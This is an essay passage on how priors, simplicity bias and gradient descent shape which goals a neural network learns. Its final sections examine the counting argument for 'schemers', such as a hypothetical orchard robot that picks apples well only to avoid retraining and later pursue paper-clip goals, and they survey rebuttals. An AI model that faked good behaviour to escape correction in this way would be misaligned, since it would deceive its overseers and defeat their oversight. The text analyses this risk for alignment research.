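Statisticians call such a prior hierarchical, because what the learner infers at one level becomes its prior at the level below. Some animal behaviour fits this pattern. Gershman and Niv note that laboratory rats are more drawn to new things than wild rats are, and that animals become warier of new things after electric shocks. Both findings make sense if an animal infers from experience how dangerous unfamiliar things tend to be.

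The learner can't acquire everything this way. In Gershman and Niv's model, people learn b for each planet, but the model takes as given what they expect of planets in general and how strongly they expect it. Another level could let people learn these too, but that level would need its own prior. Gershman and Niv also leave open how people learn which options belong together. Minds A and B likewise started with the assumption that orchards resemble one another, and with "ripe" and "red" as the candidates instead of something like Goodman's "grue". Whatever a learner has before any experience, whether from evolution or from an engineer, is innate in this sense. Even if it is quite general, it can matter a great deal because it determines what the learner concludes from its first experiences.

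### A flat prior on one thing is not flat on another

A flat prior gives every possibility the same probability, but its effect depends on whether the possibilities are utility functions, policies or settings of the network's weights. A flat prior therefore does not by itself define an unbiased learner.

Suppose a robot's network has only three weights, each either on or off, and the robot takes green pears unless all three are off. Seven of the eight possible settings lead it to take pears, so a flat prior over weights favours taking pears by 7 to 1. Real networks also have many settings that produce the same behaviour. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) report that the parameter-function map, which links weights to behaviour, gives some functions vastly more prior probability than others and favours simple ones.

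A similar mismatch arises between utility functions and policies. Suppose a robot reaches a fork in a path. The left branch leads to a pond, and the right branch leads to a second fork, with a barn one way and a hedge the other. The robot will stay wherever it ends up, and its utility depends only on that place. If we draw the utilities of the three places independently from the same range, each place is the best a third of the time, so turning right at the first fork is best two-thirds of the time. A flat prior over utility functions therefore gives odds of 2 to 1 in favor of turning right. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general result of this kind. In the paper's example, the right side of a small environment contains a copy of everything on the left and a little more, and going right is best under more reward functions than going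 left.

Lazzati and Metelli found the same problem in a popular prior for inferring people's goals, which gives equal weight to every reward function with values between −1 and 1. Some policies are optimal for a larger share of these functions than others. They constructed an alternative that gives every policy equal weight, but it has to be worked out separately for each environment. At the fork, we could make left and right equally likely by giving half the weight to utility functions that favour the pond, and a quarter each to those that favour the barn and the hedge. But in a second orchard, where the pond and the barn are both on the left, the same weights favour left by 3 to 1. Neutrality in the training environment therefore doesn't carry over to new environments, where a learner's values matter most.

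Priors over weights also complicate the claim that more red apples change nothing. That claim is true of two fixed hypotheses that predict the rewards equally well. But each policy that a network can learn corresponds to a region of weight settings, most of them slightly imperfect versions of it. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the better versions, and some regions shrink faster than others. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, work out the rate for an idealised Bayesian form of reinforcement learning. After n episodes, a region around a policy has a posterior weight of roughly

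e^(−nG) × n^(−λ)

where G is the policy's regret, meaning how far its average reward falls short of the best possible, and λ measures its complexity. If two policies both have zero regret and their λ differs by 1, going from a thousand episodes to a million multiplies the odds in favour of the simpler one by about 1,000. So more red apples can favour one reward-compatible goal over another, even though the apples contain no information about which one the farmer intended.

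By the same formula, a simple policy can remain more probable for many episodes than one that earns more reward. The better policy overtakes it when n / ln n reaches the difference in λ divided by the difference in regret. If the simple policy earns 0.01 points less per episode and its λ is lower by 10, this takes about 9,100 episodes. If training ends before then, this idealised learner will probably have the simpler policy.

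### Whether gradient descent acts like Bayesian sampling

A network trained by gradient descent may behave as if it applied Bayes' rule, though it never does, and in the simplest cases the match is exact. Suppose a robot predicts an object's reward as w₁ × (red) + w₂ × (ripe), with each bracket equal to 1 or 0 as before. Gradient descent adjusts the two weights to reduce the squared error. Each red, ripe apple, worth 1 point, moves both weights by the same amount until they add up to 1. If they started at 0.3 and 0.1, they end at 0.6 and 0.4. The difference between them is still 0.2, and more of these apples change nothing because no error remains. The starting weights act as the prior. Mingard and colleagues cite a proof that, for linear models of this kind, gradient descent from normally distributed starting weights draws exact samples from a Bayesian posterior.

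Larger networks are harder to analyse. Engineers train them with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is noisy because it estimates each step from a small random batch of data. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that, with a suitable constant step size, the weights move around a solution in a way that approximates a Bayesian posterior. This result describes SGD's behaviour near a solution it has already found, but not which solution it finds. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) adds that SGD would match a standard method of Bayesian sampling if its noise were the same everywhere and in every direction.

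Mingard and colleagues tested the idea by training a network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 10,000 images and stopping as soon as it made no errors on them. They then recorded its answers on 100 new images. Each of the 2^100, or about 10^30, possible sets of answers counts as a different function that fits the training data. They repeated the experiment a million times from random starting weights to see how often SGD reached each function. They also estimated how often each function would turn up if they drew weights at random and kept only the networks that fitted the training data. This second distribution is the Bayesian posterior, with the untrained network as the prior.

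The two distributions were very similar. They shared 913 functions, which made up 97.7% of SGD's results and 99.96% of the Bayesian ones. The two methods usually gave a function probabilities within a factor of ten of each other, and under both, a few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the total probability. The researchers found similar agreement for other networks, other versions of SGD, and other data, including film reviews and clothing. They concluded that most of the inductive bias is present before training starts.

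SGD's results matched the Bayesian ones much less closely when 20% of the training labels were replaced with random ones. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the Bayesian results but only 24.3% of SGD's. Mingard and colleagues explain that a function's Bayesian probability depends on how much of the weight space produces it, while its probability under SGD depends on how many starting points lead to it. If some functions take up vastly more space than others, more starting points probably lead to them too. When the differences are smaller, as with random labels, other features of training can outweigh them.

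This limits what we can conclude about values from the result. A tenfold error hardly matters when probabilities range over dozens of orders of magnitude, but it could turn odds of 4 to 1 for "ripe" into 2.5 to 1 for "red". If the leading candidates for a learner's goal have fairly similar prior weights, the details of SGD may determine which one the learner acquires.

The comparison itself is also open to doubt, because the Bayesian estimates used an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, avoided this approximation by studying small networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. They used a method from physics to estimate how accurately a network chosen at random from all those that fit the training data would typically recognise handwritten digits.

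| Training images | Accuracy of a typical random network that fits them | Accuracy after gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

Gradient descent added a useful bias, although its advantage generally shrank as the data grew. Pakman and colleagues suggest that this shrinking advantage explains why earlier experiments with different amounts of data disagreed. The network's shape also matters. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves, for a simplified type of network, that random sampling fails to generalise when the network is wide relative to its depth and succeeds when it is deep relative to its width.

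All these tests used data labelled with correct answers. To test reinforcement learning, Elliott and colleagues trained an agent to move a mouse to some cheese, which was in the top-left corner more often than anywhere else. At first the agent moved up and left at random. Later it headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally it went straight to the cheese. Regret fell sharply at each change while estimated complexity rose, as the Bayesian theory predicts. The researchers leave open how closely SGD's results match their posterior.

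### When the order of training matters

Bayes' rule multiplies likelihood ratios, so it gives the same answer whatever order the evidence comes in, but the result of gradient descent may depend on the order. For example, suppose the robot that predicts rewards from redness and ripeness starts with both weights at zero. If it trains on red, ripe apples until its error is gone, both weights reach 0.5. If it then trains only on ripe green apples, also worth 1 point, the weight on ripeness rises to 1. The weight on redness stays at 0.5 because green apples have zero redness, which makes the gradient for that weight zero, so the robot values a red ball at 0.5.

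With the green apples first, the weight on ripeness rises to 1 straight away. The red apples then produce no error, so the weight on redness stays at zero and the robot assigns no value to the ball. The two robots started with the same weights and saw the same apples, so no prior over "ripe" and "red" can account for the difference between them. Mixing the apples and training until all the errors disappear would remove that difference, since only a weight of 1 on ripeness and 0 on redness fits both kinds. Experiments on small agents have found that larger networks can show such path dependence too.

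Reinforcement learning makes order matter in another way, because a learner's own choices determine what it gets evidence about. A robot that tries a few red leaves early will learn that they earn nothing, while a copy that ignores them won't. Bayes' rule can account for this difference, since the two robots have seen different evidence. But learners with the same prior, in the same orchard, can still end up with different values.

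Even then, one can count how many trained copies of the robot go for the ball. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) suggests that it may be quicker to estimate directly what share of starting weights leads to a given behaviour. Saying that the learner has a prior makes the further claim that one set of prior odds, combined with the evidence, predicts these counts for any training data. If the order of training changes the counts, they describe the learner and its training schedule together, so a new schedule requires a new count.

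## Why neural networks favour simple functions, and what makes a value simple

In the example of minds A and B, we assumed their odds for "ripe" and "red". In a neural network, such odds come partly from a bias towards simple functions. Researchers can measure this bias before training starts. Whether "ripe" is simpler than "red" depends on how we define simplicity.

### Description length

One measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. We can apply it to a function by listing the function's answers to every possible input in a fixed order. Suppose the robot senses seven yes-or-no features of an object, such as whether it is red, round or ripe. There are 2^7 = 128 combinations, so any rule for what to pick is a string of 128 zeros and ones. If redness comes first in the ordering, "pick red things"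 is 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which a very short program can print. A rule made by tossing a coin 128 times will almost certainly have no program much shorter than a list of the tosses. Simple rules are rare. There are fewer than 2^118 programs shorter than 118 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the 2^128 possible rules can have a program that short.

These lengths can differ between programming languages by a constant, which people often ignore. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith says in the report *Scheming AIs* that it isn't clear when this is safe. It isn't safe for the robot's rules, because a constant of a few hundred bits would outweigh any difference between 128-bit strings. No program can compute K for every string, so researchers estimate it with compression methods such as Lempel-Ziv, which look for repeated patterns.

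People who call a trained network's algorithm simple may mean that it would be short if rewritten in a language like Python. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters the network uses for the algorithm, which avoids choosing a language because the architecture takes its place. He also warns against calling something simple merely because its prior probability is high, since that would make it true by definition that learners favour simple things.

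### The bias of random networks

A network with random weights already computes some function, and that function is usually simple. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argue that the probability P(f) of drawing weights that produce a function f obeys

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability that a function can have.

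If a network is likely to compute a particular function when its weights are drawn at random, that function must have a short description, as long as the network itself is easy to describe. This follows from data compression, where more probable things get shorter labels. An efficient code gives a function with a probability of 1 in 1,024 a label of about 10 bits. Anyone who knows the architecture and the rule for drawing weights could work out which function the label stands for, so the label and a description of the network together amount to a program for the function.

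The bound allows a simple function to be improbable, and a network that produced every function equally often would also satisfy it. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the argument shows only what form a bias would take if there is one. Carlsmith suspects that the bound has almost no content, since something like it seems to hold for any distribution over weights. He finds the experiments more interesting because they use practical measures of complexity such as Lempel-Ziv.

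In the main experiment, the researchers sampled up to ten billion sets of random weights for a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, like the robot's. If all 2^128 possible functions had been equally likely, the same one would almost certainly never have appeared twice. Instead, some functions appeared many times, and the researchers estimated that the functions' probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. All the common functions had low complexity.

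This still doesn't show that the bias explains what trained networks do, since some other property of the networks might be responsible. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by varying the bias. They used networks whose units apply an S-shaped function called tanh, because widening the spread of these networks' starting weights weakens the bias. Each network learned the answers to 64 of the 128 possible inputs and was then tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any given set of 64 answers perfectly.

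When the target was simple, the strongly biased network generalised much better than the weakly biased one. Both did badly on very complex targets. The strongly biased network most often learned a function simpler than the target, while the weakly biased one tended to learn functions that were too complex.

Even the weakly biased network made the simplest functions about 10^25 times more probable than the average function. That isn't enough to make simple functions more likely overall, because the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the probability of each function halves with each bit, the two effects cancel, and the network is about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.9K), where K is the complexity in bits, the total probability at each level of complexity grows as 2^(0.1K). The functions at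 one level are then together 1,024 times as probable as those 100 bits simpler.

Mingard and colleagues multiplied the measured prior by an estimate of how well functions of each complexity fit the training data. The product predicted fairly well how complex the functions found by gradient descent would be. Image classifiers showed the same general pattern, though they were too large for the full calculation. The researchers suspect that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from further biases that the training procedure adds.

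### How the architecture changes the bias

Each unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through a fixed activation function. ReLU, a popular choice, leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave random weights to networks of many designs, fed them a grid of inputs and measured how rapidly the output varied across the grid. They found that the bias towards simplicity depends on particular parts of the design.

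| Part of the design | Complexity of the functions that random weights produce |
|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activation functions | Lower |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard range | Lower |
| Residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged | Lower |
| More units in each layer | No effect |
| Tanh, Gaussian or sine activation functions | Higher |
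| More layers | Higher, but not with ReLU |
| Multiplying internal values together, as attention layers do | Higher |

Language models combine parts that bias them towards simple functions with parts that bias them towards complex ones. An untrained GPT-2, an early language model, produced fairly repetitive sequences, and changing its activation function made them more or less repetitive, depending on the replacement. A network built to have no preference between slowly and rapidly varying functions turned out to be practically useless.

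One of their experiments resembles the robot's choice between red and ripe. Each training image showed a handwritten digit beside a band of colour, and the network had to output a number that matched both the digit and the strength of the colour, so it could succeed by using either one. When the researchers tested it on images in which the two disagreed, networks with the strongest bias towards simplicity relied on the colour. Reliance on the digit peaked when the bias was intermediate, and fell again when the network favoured still more complex functions. The choice of activation function may therefore affect which features a network uses.

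How strongly a network should favour simple functions depends on the task. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* used training to find a good activation function for each of several tasks. The result for image classification was almost the same as ReLU, but some other tasks benefited from a bias towards more complex functions. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to hard problems. Evolution took millions of years to solve these problems, so a trivial solution probably relies on a superficial feature that won't work on other data. The paper uses a deliberately small network to detect such shortcuts in a dataset.

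### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which grew out of Sumio Watanabe's work in statistics, measures simplicity by how freely one can change a network's weights without making it worse. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives an introduction. For the weight settings around a given solution, the theory defines a free energy, which after n training examples is roughly

F = nL + λ log n

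L is the solution's loss, the average error per example that training tries to reduce. λ is the learning coefficient, which measures complexity, and the logarithm is natural. The posterior probability of the region is proportional to e^(−F), which equals e^(−nL) × n^(−λ), so a solution with lower free energy is more probable. This formula is the same as the earlier one for reinforcement learning, with loss in place of regret.

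λ describes how fast the volume of acceptable weight settings shrinks as we tolerate less error. If we accept only settings whose loss is within ε of the best, their volume shrinks in proportion to ε^λ as ε gets smaller. Suppose the robot that predicts an object's reward as w₁ × (red) + w₂ × (ripe) sees only red, ripe apples. Any two weights that add up to 1 are then perfect, so the acceptable settings form a strip. Cutting the tolerated squared error to a hundredth makes the strip a tenth as wide, so λ is 1/2. If the robot also sees ripe green apples, only one pair of weights is perfect, and the acceptable settings form a small oval around it. The same cut makes the oval a tenth as long and a tenth as wide, so its area falls to a hundredth and λ is 1. In simple cases like these, each independent direction in which changing the weights raises the loss adds 1/2 to λ, and directions that leave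 the loss unchanged add nothing.

After n examples, settings whose losses differ by less than about 1/n are hard to tell apart. The volume of settings within about 1/n of the lowest loss is proportional to (1/n)^λ, which gives the factor n^(−λ).

Suppose two solutions have the same loss, but one has a λ that is lower by 0.5. If we ignore constants and smaller terms, the formula favours that solution by n^0.5 to 1, which is 10 to 1 after 100 examples, 100 to 1 after 10,000 and 1,000 to 1 after a million. More data of the same kind therefore strengthens the bias, as more red apples did for the idealised reinforcement learner. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies this comparison to grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later.

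Now suppose the simpler solution has a λ lower by 10 but a loss higher by 0.001. The natural log of the odds in its favour is then 10 log n − 0.001n.

| Examples | Gain from lower λ | Cost of higher loss | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 92.1 | 10 | 10^36 to 1 for the simpler |
| 100,000 | 115.1 | 100 | 3.7 million to 1 for the simpler |
| 117,000 | 116.7 | 117 | Even |
| 200,000 | 122.1 | 200 | 10^34 to 1 for the more complex |

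The simpler solution keeps a huge lead for most of this time, then loses it quickly. In the mouse-and-cheese experiment, Elliott and colleagues also found that the estimated λ kept falling slowly after the agent had learned to go straight to the cheese. The agent's behaviour hardly changed meanwhile, so it seems to have drifted towards simpler ways of implementing the same policy.

### How much of this holds for large networks

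Watanabe's results are exact for an idealised Bayesian learner whose model meets certain conditions. Whether gradient descent selects solutions the same way is an open problem, according to Levine. In small networks, estimates of λ often jump when new internal structure forms, which fits the theory but doesn't prove it.

Even measuring λ is difficult in large networks. The usual method moves the weights randomly around their trained values and records how much the loss rises on average. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) applies it to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Researchers have used such methods on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on a reward model with 9 billion. But in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found that standard settings move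 each weight by several times its own size and change the model's predictions. The resulting estimate may then contain little information about the solution that training found. When they kept the weights close enough to their trained values to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected only the assumed prior.

Ji and colleagues therefore developed a more careful measurement and tested it on bracket matching in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. They first identified which of the model's 144 components match brackets by switching components off and making other interventions. In the fully trained model, switching off components with a higher estimated λ tended to have a larger effect, with a rank correlation of 0.64. For brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16.

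*Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses related methods to correct biases in reward models by changing their training data. It doesn't test whether gradient descent converges to the solution with the lowest λ when several fit equally well. This is the claim that matters most for values, and it remains a conjecture for large networks.

Levine reduces CoinRun to a one-dimensional game in which "move right" and "go to the coin" fit the training data equally well. If the policy is linear in its inputs, a theorem shows that the encoding of those inputs, not the starting weights, determines which of the two the learner follows. For ordinary networks, the question is open even with only two hidden units.

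Which value is simpler for the robot to learn depends partly on how its inputs are encoded. Suppose its camera signals redness with a 10 and ripeness with a 1, using 0 when either is absent, and the weights on both signals start at zero. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so training on red, ripe apples worth 1 point ends with weights of 10/101 for redness and 1/101 for ripeness. The robot then values a red ball at 10 × 10/101 = 0.99 and a ripe green pear at 0.01. Swapping the two scales would swap these values.

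### Values as pointers into a world model

A more capable learner has concepts as well as raw inputs, so how simple a value is depends on what the learner's world model already contains. Conditional complexity, K(U | W), measures this as the length of the shortest program that computes the utility function U when given the world model W as input. If W has a concept of the thing that U is about, the program can point to that concept. Otherwise, it has to define the thing from scratch.

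If the robot's concepts are numbered from most to least accessible, specifying concept N takes about log₂ N bits. The figures below are invented, but the differences in how hard the concepts are to build are plausible. The concept "red" takes only a few comparisons of colour values, the reward count requires some representation of the camera and counter, and what the farmer wants requires a model of a person.

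| The robot acts for | Cost of building the concept | Place in the catalogue | Cost of a pointer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red things in the basket | 50 bits | 200 | 8 bits |
| A high reward count | 2,000 bits | 30,000 | 15 bits |
| What the farmer wants | 100,000 bits | 20,000 | 15 bits |

Suppose that each extra bit halves a value's prior probability. A robot that has to build its concepts starts with odds of 2^99,950 to 1 for "red" over what the farmer wants. If it already has the concepts, the odds are only 2^7, or 128, to 1. In the earlier example, each ripe green apple that earned a point shifted the odds by a factor of 20 against "red". Two such apples would be enough to overcome odds of 128 to 1, but overcoming odds of 2^99,950 to 1 would take about 23,000. The reward count also loses its large advantage over the farmer's wishes once both take 15 bits to specify.

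A small network that starts from random weights and trains only in the orchard is close to the first case, since it has little need for a concept of the farmer. A language model is closer to the second, because predicting text requires it to represent many human concepts. Carlsmith roughly estimates that if a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of them to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million parameters. The model needs these parameters whatever its goals are, because it uses such concepts to understand its situation.

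Carlsmith also doubts that complex concepts need longer pointers. He compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to represent, but once a model has both concepts, it is unclear why pointing to one as a goal should take more parameters than pointing to the other. Even a model with 2^50 concepts could give each a 50-bit label. At one parameter per bit, a simpler pointer would typically save at most 50 of the model's trillion parameters.

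How much a 50-bit difference in complexity matters depends on why training favours simplicity. If training favours simple goals because they free up parameters for other uses, saving 50 bits is negligible. If a goal's prior probability halves with each added bit, the simpler goal is favoured by about 10^15 to 1. The experiments on random networks found something like this halving, but they measured the probabilities of whole functions, not of goals added to a trained world model, so they don't settle which account applies to values.

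### A short pointer or a long list

Discussions of AI motives often assume that human values are complicated. On this view, values such as fairness, privacy, friendship and novelty form a long list that can't be derived from any short principle, and leaving one out could do great harm. The opposing view is that a learner good at predicting people already has most of the list in its world model, so its utility function only needs to refer to what is already represented there.

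In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made a similar assumption when they proposed that agents should learn from feedback what users want. They noted that machine learning copes well with fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. They added that some intentions may lack a "simple, crisp formalization", in which case a machine would have to learn them.

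Both views can be right, since a short pointer can refer to a long list. The harder question is whether the world model has a concept that matches the list, and whether training would select that concept over similar ones. A good world model would represent what the farmer wants, what she says she wants and what she would praise, because each helps to predict her behaviour. The pointers to these concepts would be similar in length, and in the orchard all three concepts lead to the same rewards. A concept that predicts ordinary conversation well may still be wrong about situations that nobody has discussed. And if the learner later revises the concept, the pointer will refer to something new, whereas a list written into the utility function would not change.

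A bias towards simplicity, like other assumptions about the world's regularity, is easier to justify for facts than for values. Carlsmith observes that unless some form of moral realism is correct, there are no true goals that the bias could help a learner discover.

### When brevity is not enough

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. Leonid Levin proposed a measure that adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the program's length. Suppose recognising red takes the robot about a thousand steps, and working out what the farmer wants takes a billion. The totals are then about 8 + 10 = 18 bits and 15 + 30 = 45 bits. If each bit of this total halved the prior, the odds for red would be about 134 million to 1, up from 128 to 1.

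The number of layers in a network limits how many steps it can perform in sequence before it acts, though a language model can take more steps by writing out its reasoning. Some very short programs need too many steps to be useful. Carlsmith mentions one that would simulate a simple universe until intelligent beings arose and supplied the required output, and he gives little weight to arguments based on such programs.

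Some rules are short and quick to run but still hard for a network to learn. Teney and colleagues trained networks to add up several whole numbers, divide by 4 and say whether the remainder was at most 2. One line of Python can do this, but ReLU networks fitted the training examples and then failed on new ones. Levine describes a related theorem that networks learn rules depending on only a few inputs in stages, and how long each stage takes to begin depends on how many inputs the network has to combine at once. "Red" is easy to learn because redness alone predicts reward. If reward went to objects with an odd number of three particular features, and each feature occurred independently and half the time, no single feature or pair would predict it. The robot would have to combine all three before it improved.

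If brevity alone determined what a learner values, it could end up with a goal unrelated to its training. Carlsmith imagines a model trained to collect gold coins that acquires the goal of maximising hydrogen, because hydrogen happens to be the easiest thing to specify. The model collects coins because it predicts that doing so will serve that goal. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions and suggests that things that mattered in training may be easier to turn into goals. One reason to agree with him is that gradient descent mainly strengthens computations that contributed to rewarded actions, and a concept of hydrogen would contribute little to collecting coins.

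## Whether the number of possible goals makes misaligned values likely

Hydrogen is one of countless goals that a model could pursue by collecting gold coins. Some researchers argue that training is likely to produce a goal of this kind simply because there are so many. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines this counting argument as a reason to expect "schemers", AI systems that perform well in training to gain power later. The orchard robot would be a schemer if it wanted to cover the valley in paper clips, understood that the farmer would retrain it if it picked badly, and so picked apples well until it had a chance to pursue its own goal.

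### The argument step by step

Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. The argument then runs as follows:

1. To earn high reward without scheming, a model needs a fairly specific goal. It has to want gold coins, something that almost always accompanies them in training, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can want almost anything, provided that the goal extends beyond the period over which training rewards it. It might want as many paper clips, or as much happiness, as possible over all of time.
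3. Among the models that would earn high reward, there are therefore more schemers than non-schemers.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

The second step works only if the model understands the training process and performing well serves its goal, for example by preventing training from changing that goal. A small network that has learned only to pick apples can't reason about any of this.

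According to the counting argument, most models that earn high reward are schemers. The count covers only these models to allow for selection by reward. A simpler argument, that aligned goals are unlikely because they are rare among all possible goals, leaves out how strongly training selects. Carlsmith illustrates this mistake with car factories, which reliably build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not a car.

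Carlsmith calls the direct move from step 3 to step 4 the strict counting argument, and he doesn't endorse it. It assumes that training is about equally likely to produce each of the models counted, even though schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that might affect which of them gradient descent produces. Suppose a town has ten Chinese restaurants and one Mexican restaurant, and Bob had dinner at one of them. The probability that he ate Chinese food is 10/11, or 91%, if we treat all the restaurants as equally likely, but 50% if we treat the two cuisines as equally likely. But if Bob loves Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters.

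Even if schemer-like goals vastly outnumber other goals, their number might not matter much. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for each non-schemer-like goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the possibilities, 100 steps are enough to cancel this advantage, and training a large model may take more than a million. But this requires something in training to favour the non-schemers, since both groups earn high reward. Carlsmith's main candidate is the extra reasoning a schemer has to do, which may slow it down or reduce its reward.

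Carlsmith is persuaded by a looser version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so without a good account of why training would avoid them all, scheming deserves substantial weight. The number of goals still matters. For example, a model could also perform well because it wanted its developers to get pay rises, but he gives that possibility little weight because it is only one goal. He admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled. Taking all the arguments together, he puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a capable, goal-directed model trained by standard methods.

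### The same reasoning applied to overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) object that the counting argument would also prove that neural networks can't generalise. A network overfits if it does well on its training data but badly on new data. To generalise, it has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas an overfitting network can give any answers outside the training data. There are therefore many more ways to overfit than to generalise, so by the same reasoning we should expect networks to overfit.

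Their example is a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answers to all the training problems. Almost none of these functions get even half of the other sums right, but the network still generalised to new sums. The argument also implies that wider networks should generalise worse, since they can compute more functions, but with suitable training settings they generalise as well or better.

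Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the bad functions. Goldstein's team deliberately trained networks to fit the training data almost perfectly but fail on new data. These networks scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%, while ordinary training reached 98.5%. The bad networks were often close to the good one in weight space, but ordinary training didn't end up at any of them.

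It is a mistake to treat every function that fits the data as equally likely. Researchers disagree about why it is a mistake, and about whether every counting argument relies on this assumption.

### Whether equal probabilities are ever justified

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome unless there is a reason to favour some. They argue that it works for coins and dice only because people make these objects to be fair. It also gives contradictory answers when we divide up the outcomes differently. For example, if we count only two outcomes, that something happens or that it doesn't, the principle gives any event a probability of 50%.

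In a 2026 discussion of counting arguments, a critic made the same point with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle and a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random from inside the circle. A "random chord" has no definite meaning until we specify how to choose it. The same is true of a random goal, just as a flat prior over utility functions was not flat over policies.

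An opponent in that discussion replied that friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any space of possible minds, unless one uses very specific information to choose the space. The critic answered that this merely counts spaces instead of goals. Most genomes for an animal as clever as a mouse would presumably produce no legs, but evolution has produced legs many times. The opponent's point has some force for a network with random weights, but less for a trained language model, because human writing contains much specific information about what people want.

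Giving up the principle of indifference altogether is also awkward. In his reply to the essay, Carlsmith asks how likely it is that a particular resident of a town committed a murder, if all we know is that one of its 1,000 residents did. Most people would say about 1 in 1,000, although nobody designed the town to make each resident equally likely to be guilty. Belrose and Pope's objection would be more convincing if they explained why equal probabilities seem right here but not for goals.

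### Counting settings instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, thinks Belrose and Pope were wrong to count functions. In his view, one should always count the programs or weight settings that produce functions instead, because a simple function has many more of these than a complex one.

Suppose a network's memory is a string of 100 bits, and training picks at random among all the strings that fit the data. A general rule for addition takes 20 bits, and the other 80 can be anything. A network that memorises needs 60 bits to store the training answers and another 30 to determine its answers to all other addition problems, which leaves 10 bits free.

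| | Number of functions | Settings for each function | Total settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | 1 | 2^80 | 2^80 |
| Memorising | 2^30 | 2^10 | 2^40 |

Counting functions favours memorising by about a billion to 1, while counting parameter settings favours the rule by about a trillion to 1. The overfitting argument counts functions and wrongly predicts that networks memorise. Its failure doesn't refute a counting argument based on parameter settings, which correctly predicts that networks generalise.

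But this defence makes the argument for misaligned goals much harder to complete, because it requires showing that more settings of a real network's weights produce schemers than non-schemers. That is far from obvious, even though there are clearly more possible goals for schemers. Belrose replied that the claim is empirical and could easily be false. Hubinger accepts that researchers don't understand weight space well enough to make the count. He uses program length as a simplified model of it, but Belrose doubts that we can learn much about networks from results about programs.

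Alex Turner, whose earlier work showed that most reward functions favour keeping options open, now describes himself as an expert on irrelevant counting arguments. He agrees with Hubinger that the mistake is to count functions, but concludes that the published arguments provide almost no evidence that an ordinarily trained language model would become a schemer. A valid counting argument would need an estimate of how much of weight space leads to scheming. Turner's conclusion doesn't cover systems that developers deliberately train to pursue goals on their own.

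### When many complex goals outweigh one simple goal

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on the essay that counting and simplicity are two forms of the same argument. A list of goals such as "aardvark" and "abacus" is much longer than a list containing only "helpfulness". Likewise, "the goal is" followed by whatever happens to be in memory is simpler to specify than "the goal is helpfulness". A reviewer of the essay wondered why counting would still matter once we weight goals by simplicity. It matters because we have to add up the weights, and the number of goals affects the total.

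Suppose each goal has a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its description length in bits. In the earlier example, a robot with a rich world model could point to what the farmer wants in 15 bits, so that goal has a weight of 2^−15. Suppose each rival is a distant goal that the robot would pick apples to achieve, and takes 40 bits to describe. Each rival is then about 34 million (2^25) times less likely than the goal of doing what the farmer wants. Whether the rivals' combined weight exceeds the weight of that goal depends on how many rivals there are.

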